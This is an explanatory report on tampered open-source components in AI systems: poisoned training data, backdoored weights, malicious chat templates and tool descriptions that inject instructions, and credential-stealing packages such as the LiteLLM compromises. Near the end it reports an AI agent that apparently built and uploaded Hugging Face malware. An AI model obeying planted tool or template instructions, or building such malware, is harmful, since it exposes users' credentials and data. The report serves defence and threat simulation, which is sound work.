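# Tampered open-source components in AI systems and how to simulate the attack

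## The open-source parts of an AI system and what counts as tampering

Most organisations build AI systems from components that other people publish: training datasets, models, software packages that run the models, and tools that let models take actions. The AI supply chain is the people, services and steps that bring these components into the finished system. An attacker who alters one component can affect every system that uses it, without breaking into any of them directly. Security teams prepare for this partly through threat simulations, which are planned exercises where defenders respond to a realistic attack, either in discussion or on real systems.

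NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from government agencies of eight countries, sorts the components of an AI system into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts the software dependencies of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, which together cover every role from data collection to serving. The projects declare 4,664 packages directly, and these bring in another 11,508 indirectly. For every line of code in the projects themselves, the dependencies add nearly four more. No company runs exactly this collection, so the figures are a rough guide to scale. They are probably low, because the count omits the indirect dependencies of projects in C and C++.

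### An insurer's claims assistant

Take an invented insurer that wants an assistant to read claims letters, compare them with the policy and recommend payment or refusal.

The insurer starts with a dataset, a collection of examples used to train a model. It downloads a public dataset of insurance letters and suitable replies from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets. Volunteers contribute letters, and two maintainers approve the changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describes other datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there.

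The insurer next picks an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Training sets these weights, often billions of numbers, which determine how the model responds. The insurer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset, here the public letters plus its own closed claims. It does this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is added to the base model and leaves it unchanged. For letters in Spanish, it downloads a second, ready-made adapter from the hub. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model its author used, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no dependency tool enforces the match.

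Two smaller components come with the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes as numbers. The chat template arranges a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that a chat model continues, with special markers where one speaker stops and another starts. Hugging Face's developer documentation page *Chat templates* shows two models built from the same base model that use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. Users therefore have a strong reason to use the template that comes with the model.

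The insurer needs ordinary software to serve the model. A package is a bundle of code that others can install by name from a package registry, such as PyPI for Python. The insurer installs an open-source gateway, a server program that holds the access keys and passes requests from the claims desk to the model. The gateway needs other packages, which in turn need more. A transitive dependency is a package installed because another package needs it, not because the insurer chose it. All of this software runs inside a container image, a ready-made bundle of operating system, drivers and libraries.

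Finally, the insurer turns the assistant into an agent, a system in which the model works in steps and calls software tools. Separate tools look up policies, fetch weather records for the date of a storm, open web pages with repair prices, and draft payments. Each tool comes with a description of its purpose and inputs, which the model reads to decide when to call it.

The insurer keeps downloading data and packages after the system goes live. Every quarter, it retrains the model on its adjusters' corrections and the newest edition of the public dataset, and every rebuild of the server installs the packages again.

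| Component | Who can change it | When the insurer fetches it |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Contributors, maintainers, anyone who takes over their hub account | Before each training run |
| Base model weights | The publisher; anyone who uploads an altered copy under another name | When it adopts the model, and again when a server starts without a stored copy |
| Ready-made adapter | Its author, often a stranger to the base model's publisher | When it adds Spanish |
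| Tokenizer and chat template | The model's publisher; anyone who repackages the model | Together with the weights |
| Gateway package | Maintainers, and anyone who controls their registry account or build system | At each server build |
| Transitive packages | Maintainers whom the insurer never chose | At the same build, automatically |
| Container image | The image's publisher, and the publishers of whatever it contains | At each server build |
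| Agent tools and their descriptions | The developer; for a remote tool, the operator of its server | At installation; for a remote tool, at each connection |

Many of these fetches run unattended. A developer typically writes a model's name into the code and passes it to a download function. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. They then extracted recurring patterns of use from 1,156 Python files, excluding test files, and found no check of where a model came from in any of the patterns. The missing checks are more worrying than the raw counts, which overstate the danger somewhat because the most-referenced model on the list is one that Hugging Face keeps for automated testing.

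### Hashes, signatures and pinned versions

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file by a standard method. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. A signature ties the file to a person or organisation by showing that the holder of a particular private key approved that exact file. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or hash, so that later builds install the same thing as today's.

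pip's *Repeatable Installs*, documentation for Python's standard installer, presents version pinning and hash-checking as successive grades of strictness. A pinned version number still relies on the registry to serve the right file under that number. A pinned hash protects the insurer even if somebody compromises the registry. Pinning the gateway alone also leaves its transitive dependencies free to move, so the list has to cover those as well.

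A hash or signature verifies data only against its source, as NCSC New Zealand notes, and cannot reveal changes made before publication. With some ordinary software, an outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes. This doesn't work for models, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. The order of operations on the hardware varies, and small rounding differences accumulate. A matching hash shows that the insurer has the publisher's file, but the insurer still has to trust the publisher about how the file was made.

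### Poisoning, backdoors and the attack success rate

Poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker adds letters to the public dataset in which every claim that mentions a certain repair garage is paid in full. If the fine-tuned model learns this pattern, it has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the garage's name. The payload is the harmful action that a tampered component carries out. For this model it is a recommendation to pay, and for a tampered package it might be the theft of access keys. Rare triggers serve the attacker best, because a common one would spoil the model's normal performance and make users suspicious. Vassilev and colleagues therefore include rarity in their definition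 of a trojan, another common name for a backdoor.

The meaning of "poisoning" varies. Vassilev and colleagues also use "model poisoning" for attacks that change the weights directly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, find the single word insufficient because an attacker may poison training data, a stored document collection, a tool description, the system's memory or its monitoring logs. It is clearer to use "poisoning" only for training data and to name the component in other cases, as in "tampered weights" or "a tampered tool description".

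The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs. Suppose the insurer's testers take 200 claims that the assistant should refuse and add the garage's name to each, and the model recommends payment on 184. The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%. On the same 200 claims without the name, the model wrongly recommends payment 6 times, or 3%. Those 6 errors don't count towards the attack success rate, but testers need the 3% baseline to tell how much of the 92% is due to the trigger.

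### Code, learned behaviour and instructions

Tampered components do harm by running code, changing what the model has learned, or changing the instructions the model reads.

Packages run code by design, and earlier than many users expect. According to pip's *Secure installs*, the installer by default runs arbitrary code from the packages it installs and does not check for remote tampering. Saved model files can also run code when a user loads them. That code has the same rights as the program that loads the file, and it can do damage before the model answers any questions. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how, in early 2026, attackers used a malicious release of the gateway package LiteLLM to steal cloud credentials.

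A tampered dataset, set of weights or adapter can damage a model's answers by changing what the model has learned, without containing any code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, contrasts these attacks with ordinary supply-chain attacks on web software, which inject executable malware. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) likewise puts intentional changes to training data, weights and adapters in one group and code that executes on loading in another.

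An attacker can also change the model's instructions without altering its weights. The chat template is a useful target because it processes every request before the model does. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an altered template that works exactly like the original until a trigger phrase appears, then adds the attacker's directives to the model's input. The attacker needs only a way to distribute the altered download, not access to the training data or the victim's servers. Shared system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can be exploited similarly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that one compromised collection of prompt templates can pass hidden instructions to every agent that adopts them.

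This difference determines where a defender should look. Cesarano and Monperrus call scripts and prompt templates symbolic artifacts, meaning that a person can work out their behaviour by reading them. Weights and adapters are trained artifacts, and inspection alone does not reveal what they will do. Tampered code and instructions are therefore in files that a person could in principle read, although the 392 million lines in the 48-project collection are too many to read in practice. A malware scan that finds no malicious code does not rule out a backdoor in the weights. One download can also combine all of these kinds of tampering. The insurer's model folder could hold a file that runs code on loading, weights with a backdoor and an altered template, and each would need its own check.

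### Where tampering begins and ends

Tampering means deliberately changing a component, or replacing a genuine component with a harmful one, against the interests of the people who adopt it and without their knowledge. The attacker may be an outsider or the component's own maintainer.

Suppose the gateway has a programming error that lets strangers read its access keys. This is a serious weakness but not tampering, because nobody put it there on purpose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly distinguish a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone may exploit or trigger by accident, from an attack, which is an intentional act. An intruder who exploits the error attacks the insurer, but the package is still the one its maintainers meant to publish. A flaw that a maintainer planted and disguised as a mistake is tampering. The two kinds of flaw can look identical in the code, so an investigator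 may have to leave the question open until there is evidence about the person who wrote it.

A model can also learn a shortcut with no attacker involved. For example, if most of the honest claims in the insurer's files came through one broker, the model may learn to approve anything on that broker's letterhead. In a test this looks very much like a backdoor triggered by the letterhead, but it doesn't count as tampering. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and NCSC New Zealand lists biased or low-quality data separately from poisoning, as "not an intentional attack". A fraudster who discovers the shortcut and prints the letterhead deceives a finished model without altering any component.

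Propaganda is harder to classify. Suppose a political group publishes hundreds of articles to sway voters, a web crawler collects them, and a model trained on the crawl repeats their claims. Although the group acted deliberately and the model is worse for it, this isn't a poisoning attack either, because the group was trying to influence human readers rather than interfere with the model's training. It would be an attack if the group wrote or placed the articles to get them into training data. Intent is an uncomfortable criterion because the text may be the same word for word in both cases, and a data team would want to filter the articles either way. But without that criterion, every falsehood on the web would count as an attack.

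A lookalike repository that supplies a harmful file counts as tampering, so the definition cannot require a change to an existing component. For example, an attacker uploads a harmful model under a name one letter away from a popular one, and an employee of the insurer mistypes the name and downloads it. The genuine project is unaltered, its hashes and signatures are valid, and its maintainers have nothing to repair. But the insurer's machines have received the attacker's file instead of the genuine one, and everything after that is the same as if the attacker had broken into the real project. A faithful copy with a confusingly similar name does not count as tampering.

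In the last case, the running assistant's repair-price tool opens a garage's website that contains a hidden instruction to approve the invoice. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in outside content that the application feeds to the model. It is out of scope because the finished system only reads the page, and the insurer did not adopt it to build or run the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues likewise distinguish control of training data from control of resources that a model reads at run time. The defences also differ, since signed files and dependency scans do not stop instructions planted on an outside website.

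Some cases are close to the boundary. If the insurer downloads a library of repair manuals and stores it for the assistant to consult, the library is a dataset, and a doctored manual in it is a tampered component, even though the NIST taxonomy would class the resulting attack as indirect prompt injection. The sentence that is out of scope on the garage's website is in scope when it appears in the description of a tool the insurer has installed.

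## Compromised software packages and agent tools

To get into an AI system through a package, an attacker first has to publish something that people will install. One way is to steal a publishing token, a string of characters that lets a program upload releases on a maintainer's behalf, and use it to release a new version of the real package. Another is to publish a package under a deceptive name, such as a misspelling of a popular package's name, so that people install it by mistake.

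The next steps often happen without any human decision. Suppose the insurer's build file lists the gateway package without a version number. When the build server creates a new container image, pip installs the newest release from PyPI, even if an attacker uploaded it ten minutes earlier. If the file instead lists an agent framework that requires the gateway and accepts any version of it, pip installs the same malicious release as a transitive dependency.

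The number of machines at risk depends on when the malicious code runs. Some packages run code while pip installs them, which exposes the build server even if it never uses the package. Other malicious code runs at import, when a program loads the package. A malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package that appeared in May 2026 worked this way, according to the incident reports of LiteLLM (2026), so a machine that had the package but never loaded it would not have run the code. Code can also run whenever Python starts, because Python reads certain configuration files in its package folder and those files can contain commands. Any Python program on the machine then triggers the malicious code, even if the program doesn't use the package.

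The code then usually searches for credentials. Servers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, settings that any program running under the same account can read. The malware copies these, along with key files on the disk, and sends them to a server the attacker controls. If the stolen credentials include another project's publishing token, the attacker can tamper with that project too.

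In December 2022, an attacker used a duplicate package name to attack PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training and running models. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package named torchtriton, which the project kept on its own download server. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that copy instead. According to the PyTorch team's notice, only people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December were at risk. The attacker's code ran at import and sent out files that included SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote machines. The PyTorch team renamed the dependency and registered the old name on PyPI.

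### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets applications call models from many providers through one interface, so it holds the customer's key for each provider. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins through exposed gateways and other AI servers, not through tampered packages, and found that such systems can also hold database logins, customer settings and the "virtual keys" that a gateway issues to its own users. An attacker who controls the gateway can take all of these without breaking into any provider.

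The attack began with a different project, Trivy, an open-source security scanner made by the company Aqua. Many software projects run Trivy in their release pipeline, the series of automated steps that tests, packages and publishes new versions. Aqua disclosed a first breach on 1 March and started replacing its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

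On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's automation service. A tag is a label that its owner can move to different code, so projects that referred to an older version of the add-on by one of the changed tags also received the malicious code. A project that had pinned a hash would have kept the old code.

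LiteLLM's release pipeline ran Trivy. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers believe the compromise started there and that the attacker used stolen credentials to reach PyPI. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* supports the link, since the malicious Trivy release carried the same credential-stealing code. The shared code is good evidence that the same group was behind both attacks, but weaker evidence of exactly how the publishing credentials left LiteLLM's pipeline, which the maintainers described cautiously.

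At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Version 1.82.8 soon followed. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the gateway's server module and ran when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code plus a startup file. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that this file ran whenever any Python interpreter started on the machine. Both versions looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens (which control clusters of servers) and database passwords. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

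A bug in the malware helped expose it. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, noticed that his computer had run out of memory shortly after Python started. The malware's startup file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine stopped responding. McMahon had not installed LiteLLM himself; a plug-in had brought it in. He traced the problem to the package and published his findings, which spread among developers within an hour. A more carefully written payload might well have stayed on PyPI longer.

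PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. In a written version of a public briefing, LiteLLM (2026) says its team had worked with PyPI to delete them by 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM's advice to users covers the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. To be cautious, a company checking its build records should use this longer window too.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image pins its dependencies and did not use the malicious packages on PyPI. Customers who built a new container image that morning with an unpinned install command could still receive the malicious version. According to the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar (2026), several AI development tools, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, could also install LiteLLM as an unpinned transitive dependency.

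### How many organisations did the March attack reach?

The largest figures come from security companies that examined the stolen data months later. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 exposed release and build pipelines. CloudSEK stressed that finding an organisation's name in the data does not prove that anyone broke into that organisation.

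Most of this exposure probably came from Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that the stolen records start on 19 March at 18:05 UTC, more than four days before the first malicious LiteLLM release. According to CPO Magazine, SOCRadar also claims that 95% of the affected organisations had already been hit through Trivy. Security companies such as SOCRadar sell protection against such attacks and have a commercial interest in large numbers, but the timestamps make it unlikely that 40 minutes on PyPI caused all the damage. The figure of 2,500 is better read as the reach of the whole campaign.

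TeamPCP also compromised editor plug-ins and automation tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, the day before the LiteLLM releases. Investigators linked the group to tampered packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and to a worm, or self-spreading program, that planted a backdoor in other npm packages. According to Trend Micro, the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. LiteLLM was one of many projects the group could attack, but an unusually valuable one because of the keys it handles.

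### The compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German account of the second attack, the project routed releases through a private repository, signed its container images, and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. The project still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

The maintainers released their root-cause analysis on 23 October. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), the incident began on 27 May, when somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the experimental LiteLLM Agent Platform. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but did not revoke the master key.

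The agent platform held a GitHub token so that it could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to an owner of the whole GitHub organisation, although an account with narrow rights would have been enough. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token, which gave owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then ran altered automation jobs that collected secrets, and obtained similar tokens from two engineers.

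The office laptop could still have blocked the attack, but earlier that week the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. It did this to send customers daily bug fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The altered workflow took its source code from a repository whose name differed from the genuine one by one hyphen. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious package.

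Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and that four Docker tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", delivered the malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20. The article was published the day after the attack and includes the maintainers' first explanation of how the tokens were stolen, that the attacker had found them in the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server. The analysis of 23 October replaced that explanation, and LiteLLM has since marked its early updates as partly inaccurate.

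| | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Likely way in | Altered Trivy scanner in the release pipeline | Master key exposed on 27 May and never revoked |
| How the release reached PyPI | Direct upload by the attacker | LiteLLM's own pipeline, under the attacker's control |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious under four tags for about two and a half hours |
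| When the code ran | At import; in 1.82.8 also whenever Python started | Whenever Python started |

The improvements after March were aimed at an attacker who bypassed the release process, but the October attacker used that process. LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls were less independent than this suggests, because the owner's token was enough to switch off the code repository's protection and run the jobs that exposed the other two tokens. Approval by two accounts therefore did not ensure that two people had looked at the release.

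The safe choice for users also changed. In March, the official Docker image was safe, but in October anyone who pulled it under the "latest" tag received the malware. Staying on an exact earlier version would have protected users both times. Checking signatures would not have helped in October because the project's own pipeline had signed the malicious files, which matters for any policy on incoming components.

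Version 1.107.0 received about 49,000 downloads, according to figures cited by the security company Wiz. LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the time before PyPI quarantined the release. Most downloads in that period were therefore probably of older versions, which suggests that pinning limited the damage. The number of affected machines is uncertain, since one build server can download a package many times and one container image can run on many servers.

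The attacker used the stolen keys quickly. About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, Wiz saw somebody testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials and checking whether they gave access to AI models. Wiz links this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at the account owner's expense. A company that removed the package that afternoon but waited until the next day to replace its keys would have been too late to prevent this.

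Checking for the malware could also run it again. In October, LiteLLM advised affected users not to run pip first, because pip is a Python program and would trigger the startup files again. Its March instructions had begun with a pip command, even though version 1.82.8 used the same kind of startup file.

### Tools and skills for agents

The agent platform in the October attack had far more power than it needed, and the same problem makes agent tools attractive to attackers. An agent may use a tool server, which is a program that offers functions such as "look up a policy" or "send an email". Agents often connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An agent may also use plug-ins, which add functions to a particular application, or skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts that the agent reads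 when a task needs them. People download all of these from public registries, much as they do packages.

A tool's code can be malicious in the same way as a package's code. The tool server usually runs on the user's machine or inside the company's network, with whatever access the user has given it. A tool's text description can also do harm, because the model reads it. Suppose the insurer's weather tool has a new description that includes an instruction to put the customer's bank details in every request for a storm record. The tool's code may be ordinary, and it has no access to bank details. But the agent does, and a model that follows the instruction will fetch them with the policy tool and send them to the weather tool.

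A malicious tool description can influence an agent even if the agent never calls the tool, because many applications show the model all tool descriptions at the start of a session. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack using a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read a private key file and pass the contents along with the numbers, and the coding assistant in the demonstration followed them. This test on a small number of applications shows that the method can work, but not how often current models would follow such instructions.

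Criminals have already distributed malicious skills on a larger scale. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's computer, and ClawHub is the public registry for its skills. In an audit published in February 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classed 341 (about 12%) as malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

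The skills in this campaign were advertised as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video tools, and had plausible names and professional-looking documentation. Their instructions included a step to install a supposed prerequisite. On Apple computers, this was Atomic Stealer, known malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. A scanner that checked only for malicious code in the skill folder could miss the attack, because the folder might contain only a written instruction to download something from elsewhere.

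The 12% figure is weak evidence of how many people were harmed, because Koi counted registry entries, not installations, and one group can easily upload hundreds of near-identical skills. Koi also has a commercial interest, since it sells products for checking such downloads. The figure does show how easily hostile entries can accumulate in an open registry that has few publishing requirements. At the time, ClawHub required little more than a GitHub account at least one week old.

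A malicious tool can also do damage without stealing any passwords. In September 2025, Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had no connection with Postmark and had published 15 versions that worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Users had given the tool permission to send email, so the copies looked like normal activity.

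### Incomplete clean-ups and untouched models

Several of these attacks succeeded because an earlier clean-up was incomplete. Aqua replaced its credentials while an old token may still have worked, and LiteLLM noticed an exposed key in May but left it active until October. Deleting a malicious release is also not enough, because it doesn't remove the access used to publish the release or invalidate the keys it has already sent out. In December 2024, the maintainers of the object-detection package Ultralytics removed two versions that installed a cryptocurrency miner and released a clean one, but users then reported two more malicious versions, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*.

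Reading the public source code would not have revealed either LiteLLM attack, because the malicious code was only in the files that users downloaded. In March, the attacker uploaded altered packages without changing the GitHub repository, and in October the official source for version 1.107.0 was clean. Reviewers therefore have to examine the published package or compare it with the source.

None of the reports on these incidents describes altered model weights, poisoned training data or a backdoor in a model. Most of the attackers wanted credentials, though the Ultralytics malware mined cryptocurrency and postmark-mcp copied email. Attackers seem to have become more interested in AI during 2026, since the October malware specifically searched for the login files of Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, but the aim was still to gain access to accounts. The incidents are strong evidence that criminals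 can compromise the software around a model, though they don't show how often anyone tampers with the model itself.

An attacker could also use the same access to tamper with a model's behaviour. A gateway handles requests and answers in readable form, so malicious code inside it could change "refuse" to "pay" even while the insurer's model worked correctly. A stolen model-hub token could let an attacker replace the weights in a repository. The lack of reported attacks of this kind is only weak reassurance, because the warning signs LiteLLM published in March were file names and network addresses, which would not reveal a changed answer or a replaced model. After a compromise like this, the insurer would have to replace its keys, rebuild the gateway, and compare its stored weights with the hashes it recorded when it first downloaded them.

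## Malicious files in model repositories

The hashes the insurer recorded at its first download are useful only if the files were harmless then. A model repository is a folder on a hub that can hold weights, configuration files, a chat template, scripts and a model card (the page describing the model). Some of these files can run code on the computer that downloads them, so a model can do the same damage as a malicious package.

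### How a downloaded model runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, and for years it was the usual way to save PyTorch models. A pickle file holds a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can call almost any function available on the machine. They normally recreate a table of weights, but an attacker can include a call that starts a program while the file is loading.

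A malicious file doesn't need to contain a model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that posed as a version of the language model Qwen2 but held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's computer. The size alone was a warning, since the weights of even a small language model take up hundreds of megabytes. The repository stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it when the researcher found it.

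PyTorch 2.6 and later versions limit this attack by default, allowing only the instructions needed to rebuild weights and blocking other function calls. Servers that run older versions and programs that turn this restriction off are still exposed.

A repository can also supply Python files that the loading program runs, because a new model design may need code that the user's software doesn't have yet. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, a configuration file names the Python file, and the library runs it if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. Publishers of legitimate new models often ask users to turn it on, so users can easily treat it as a routine setting. The code runs before the library reads any weights, and replacing pickle with a safer format doesn't stop it from running.

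Leaving the option off is a good precaution, but it can be bypassed. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (July 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generation models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard.

The crudest method is to include instructions in the repository that ask the user to run a malicious setup script. File formats and loader settings offer no protection against this, because the user runs the attacker's program directly.

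### What safetensors and GGUF leave open

Safetensors and GGUF store weights as labelled blocks of numbers, called tensors. People mostly use GGUF to run models on their own computers, with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Loading either format doesn't rebuild Python objects, so the file can't call functions as a pickle file can. To run code, an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program. These formats are safer than pickle, but they don't protect against harmful behaviour trained into the weights or a tampered chat template.

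The template is a small program that arranges each conversation before the model reads it. It is written in Jinja, a language for generating text. GGUF stores the template inside the model file. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that repositories using safetensors have the same problem, because they also include the template, in a separate file.

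If a server processes the template with ordinary Jinja inside Python, a malicious template may be able to reach Python's functions and run commands. Transformers blocks this by processing templates in a restricted environment called a sandbox, and programs such as llama.cpp use a limited template engine with no Python behind it. But an attacker can also use the template to add text to the conversation without it appearing in the chat window. A sandbox won't stop this, because templates normally add text.

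Pillar Security described this attack on GGUF files in July 2025 and warned that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. According to TechIntelPro, Hugging Face and LM Studio replied that they did not consider the problem a direct vulnerability, which left users to vet the models themselves. The software does work as its designers intended, so their position is defensible in a narrow sense, but it relies on users reading a file that most of them don't know exists.

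GGUF has another gap that safetensors doesn't. The start of a GGUF file lists where each tensor is, and the loader reads only those parts, so an attacker can add a program after the last tensor and the model will still work normally. The safetensors loader rejects a file whose tensors don't fill it exactly. The added program can't start by itself, so the attacker still needs a way to extract and run it.

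### How a bad repository gets chosen

A malicious repository only works if somebody downloads it, and the easiest way to attract downloads is a misleading name. A model's address on Hugging Face is an account name followed by a model name, and anyone can use a famous model's name under their own account. OpenAI publishes its Privacy Filter model at openai/privacy-filter. An attacker published a fake at Open-OSS/privacy-filter, and a hurried reader could easily mistake Open-OSS for an official open-source account.

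Some attackers claim a model's name before the real model exists. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes an account that created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The owner could presumably have added malicious files once people began to search for those names. Attackers can also inflate download and like counts, which many users take as a sign of quality.

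An abandoned name is more dangerous for automated systems. If an author gives up an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, any program that still contains the old address may fetch the new owner's files without anyone mistyping or misjudging anything. Pinning a download to an exact commit (a saved state of the repository) helps, because the download should fail if the new owner's repository doesn't contain that commit.

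An attacker who steals a publisher's account also gains the publisher's reputation. The name, history and likes are genuine, and a new commit may be the only visible sign of the attack. A company's private registry can carry a similar risk. Suppose the insurer copies each approved model to an internal server, but anyone on the office network can write to that server. An attacker who gets into one office computer could replace an approved model under its existing name, and the claims system would load the replacement as an approved model. The insurer should give the claims system read-only access to this registry and store the list of approved hashes elsewhere.

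The attackers in the three campaigns described next all used their own accounts. Misleading names and attractive descriptions may still work well enough that attackers do not need to steal accounts, but stolen accounts are also harder to spot and so less likely to be reported.

### The fake Privacy Filter, May 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation that the company's researchers found on 7 May. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to the genuine documentation, but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

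The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. It also fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, Discord login data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and Apple computers, the command failed without any message.

Because the command was on another website, the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. Pinning the repository to one commit would have prevented changes to the script but not to the program it downloaded. To catch the attack, a reviewer would have had to notice that a supposed model loader was fetching commands from the internet.

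The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer doesn't break down the downloads in a similar way or estimate how many computers the malware infected, so the download count is almost useless as a measure of harm.

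Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. Five of the six names, listed in The Hacker News (2026), include "GGUF". A company that allowed staff to download any repository with a safe format in its name would have let these five in, even though the malicious code was in a Python file.

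### The stealer built by an AI agent, November 2026

On 24 November, the security company JFrog reported malicious repositories that an AI agent had apparently built. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent, an offensive security system called ARTEX running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had created, uploaded and tested the files. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

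The first repository was presented as a tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, but contained code for stealing credentials. The agent had put this code in two pickle files and in Python files that run when a user allows remote code. It had also written a chat template designed to escape Jinja's sandbox. A current version of PyTorch with default settings would have blocked the pickle files, and Transformers would have blocked the template, but the Python files would still have run for a user who had allowed remote code.

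The code sent the information it collected to another Hugging Face repository through the hub's normal upload function. A company that lets its model servers contact the hub might therefore see nothing unusual in its network records. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from the hub but blocking uploads, which takes little effort and wouldn't interfere with most deployments.

Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the stealer accidentally ran on the agent's own machine. It published the agent's API key, database password and task list, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, offered another fake model. This one had no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it.

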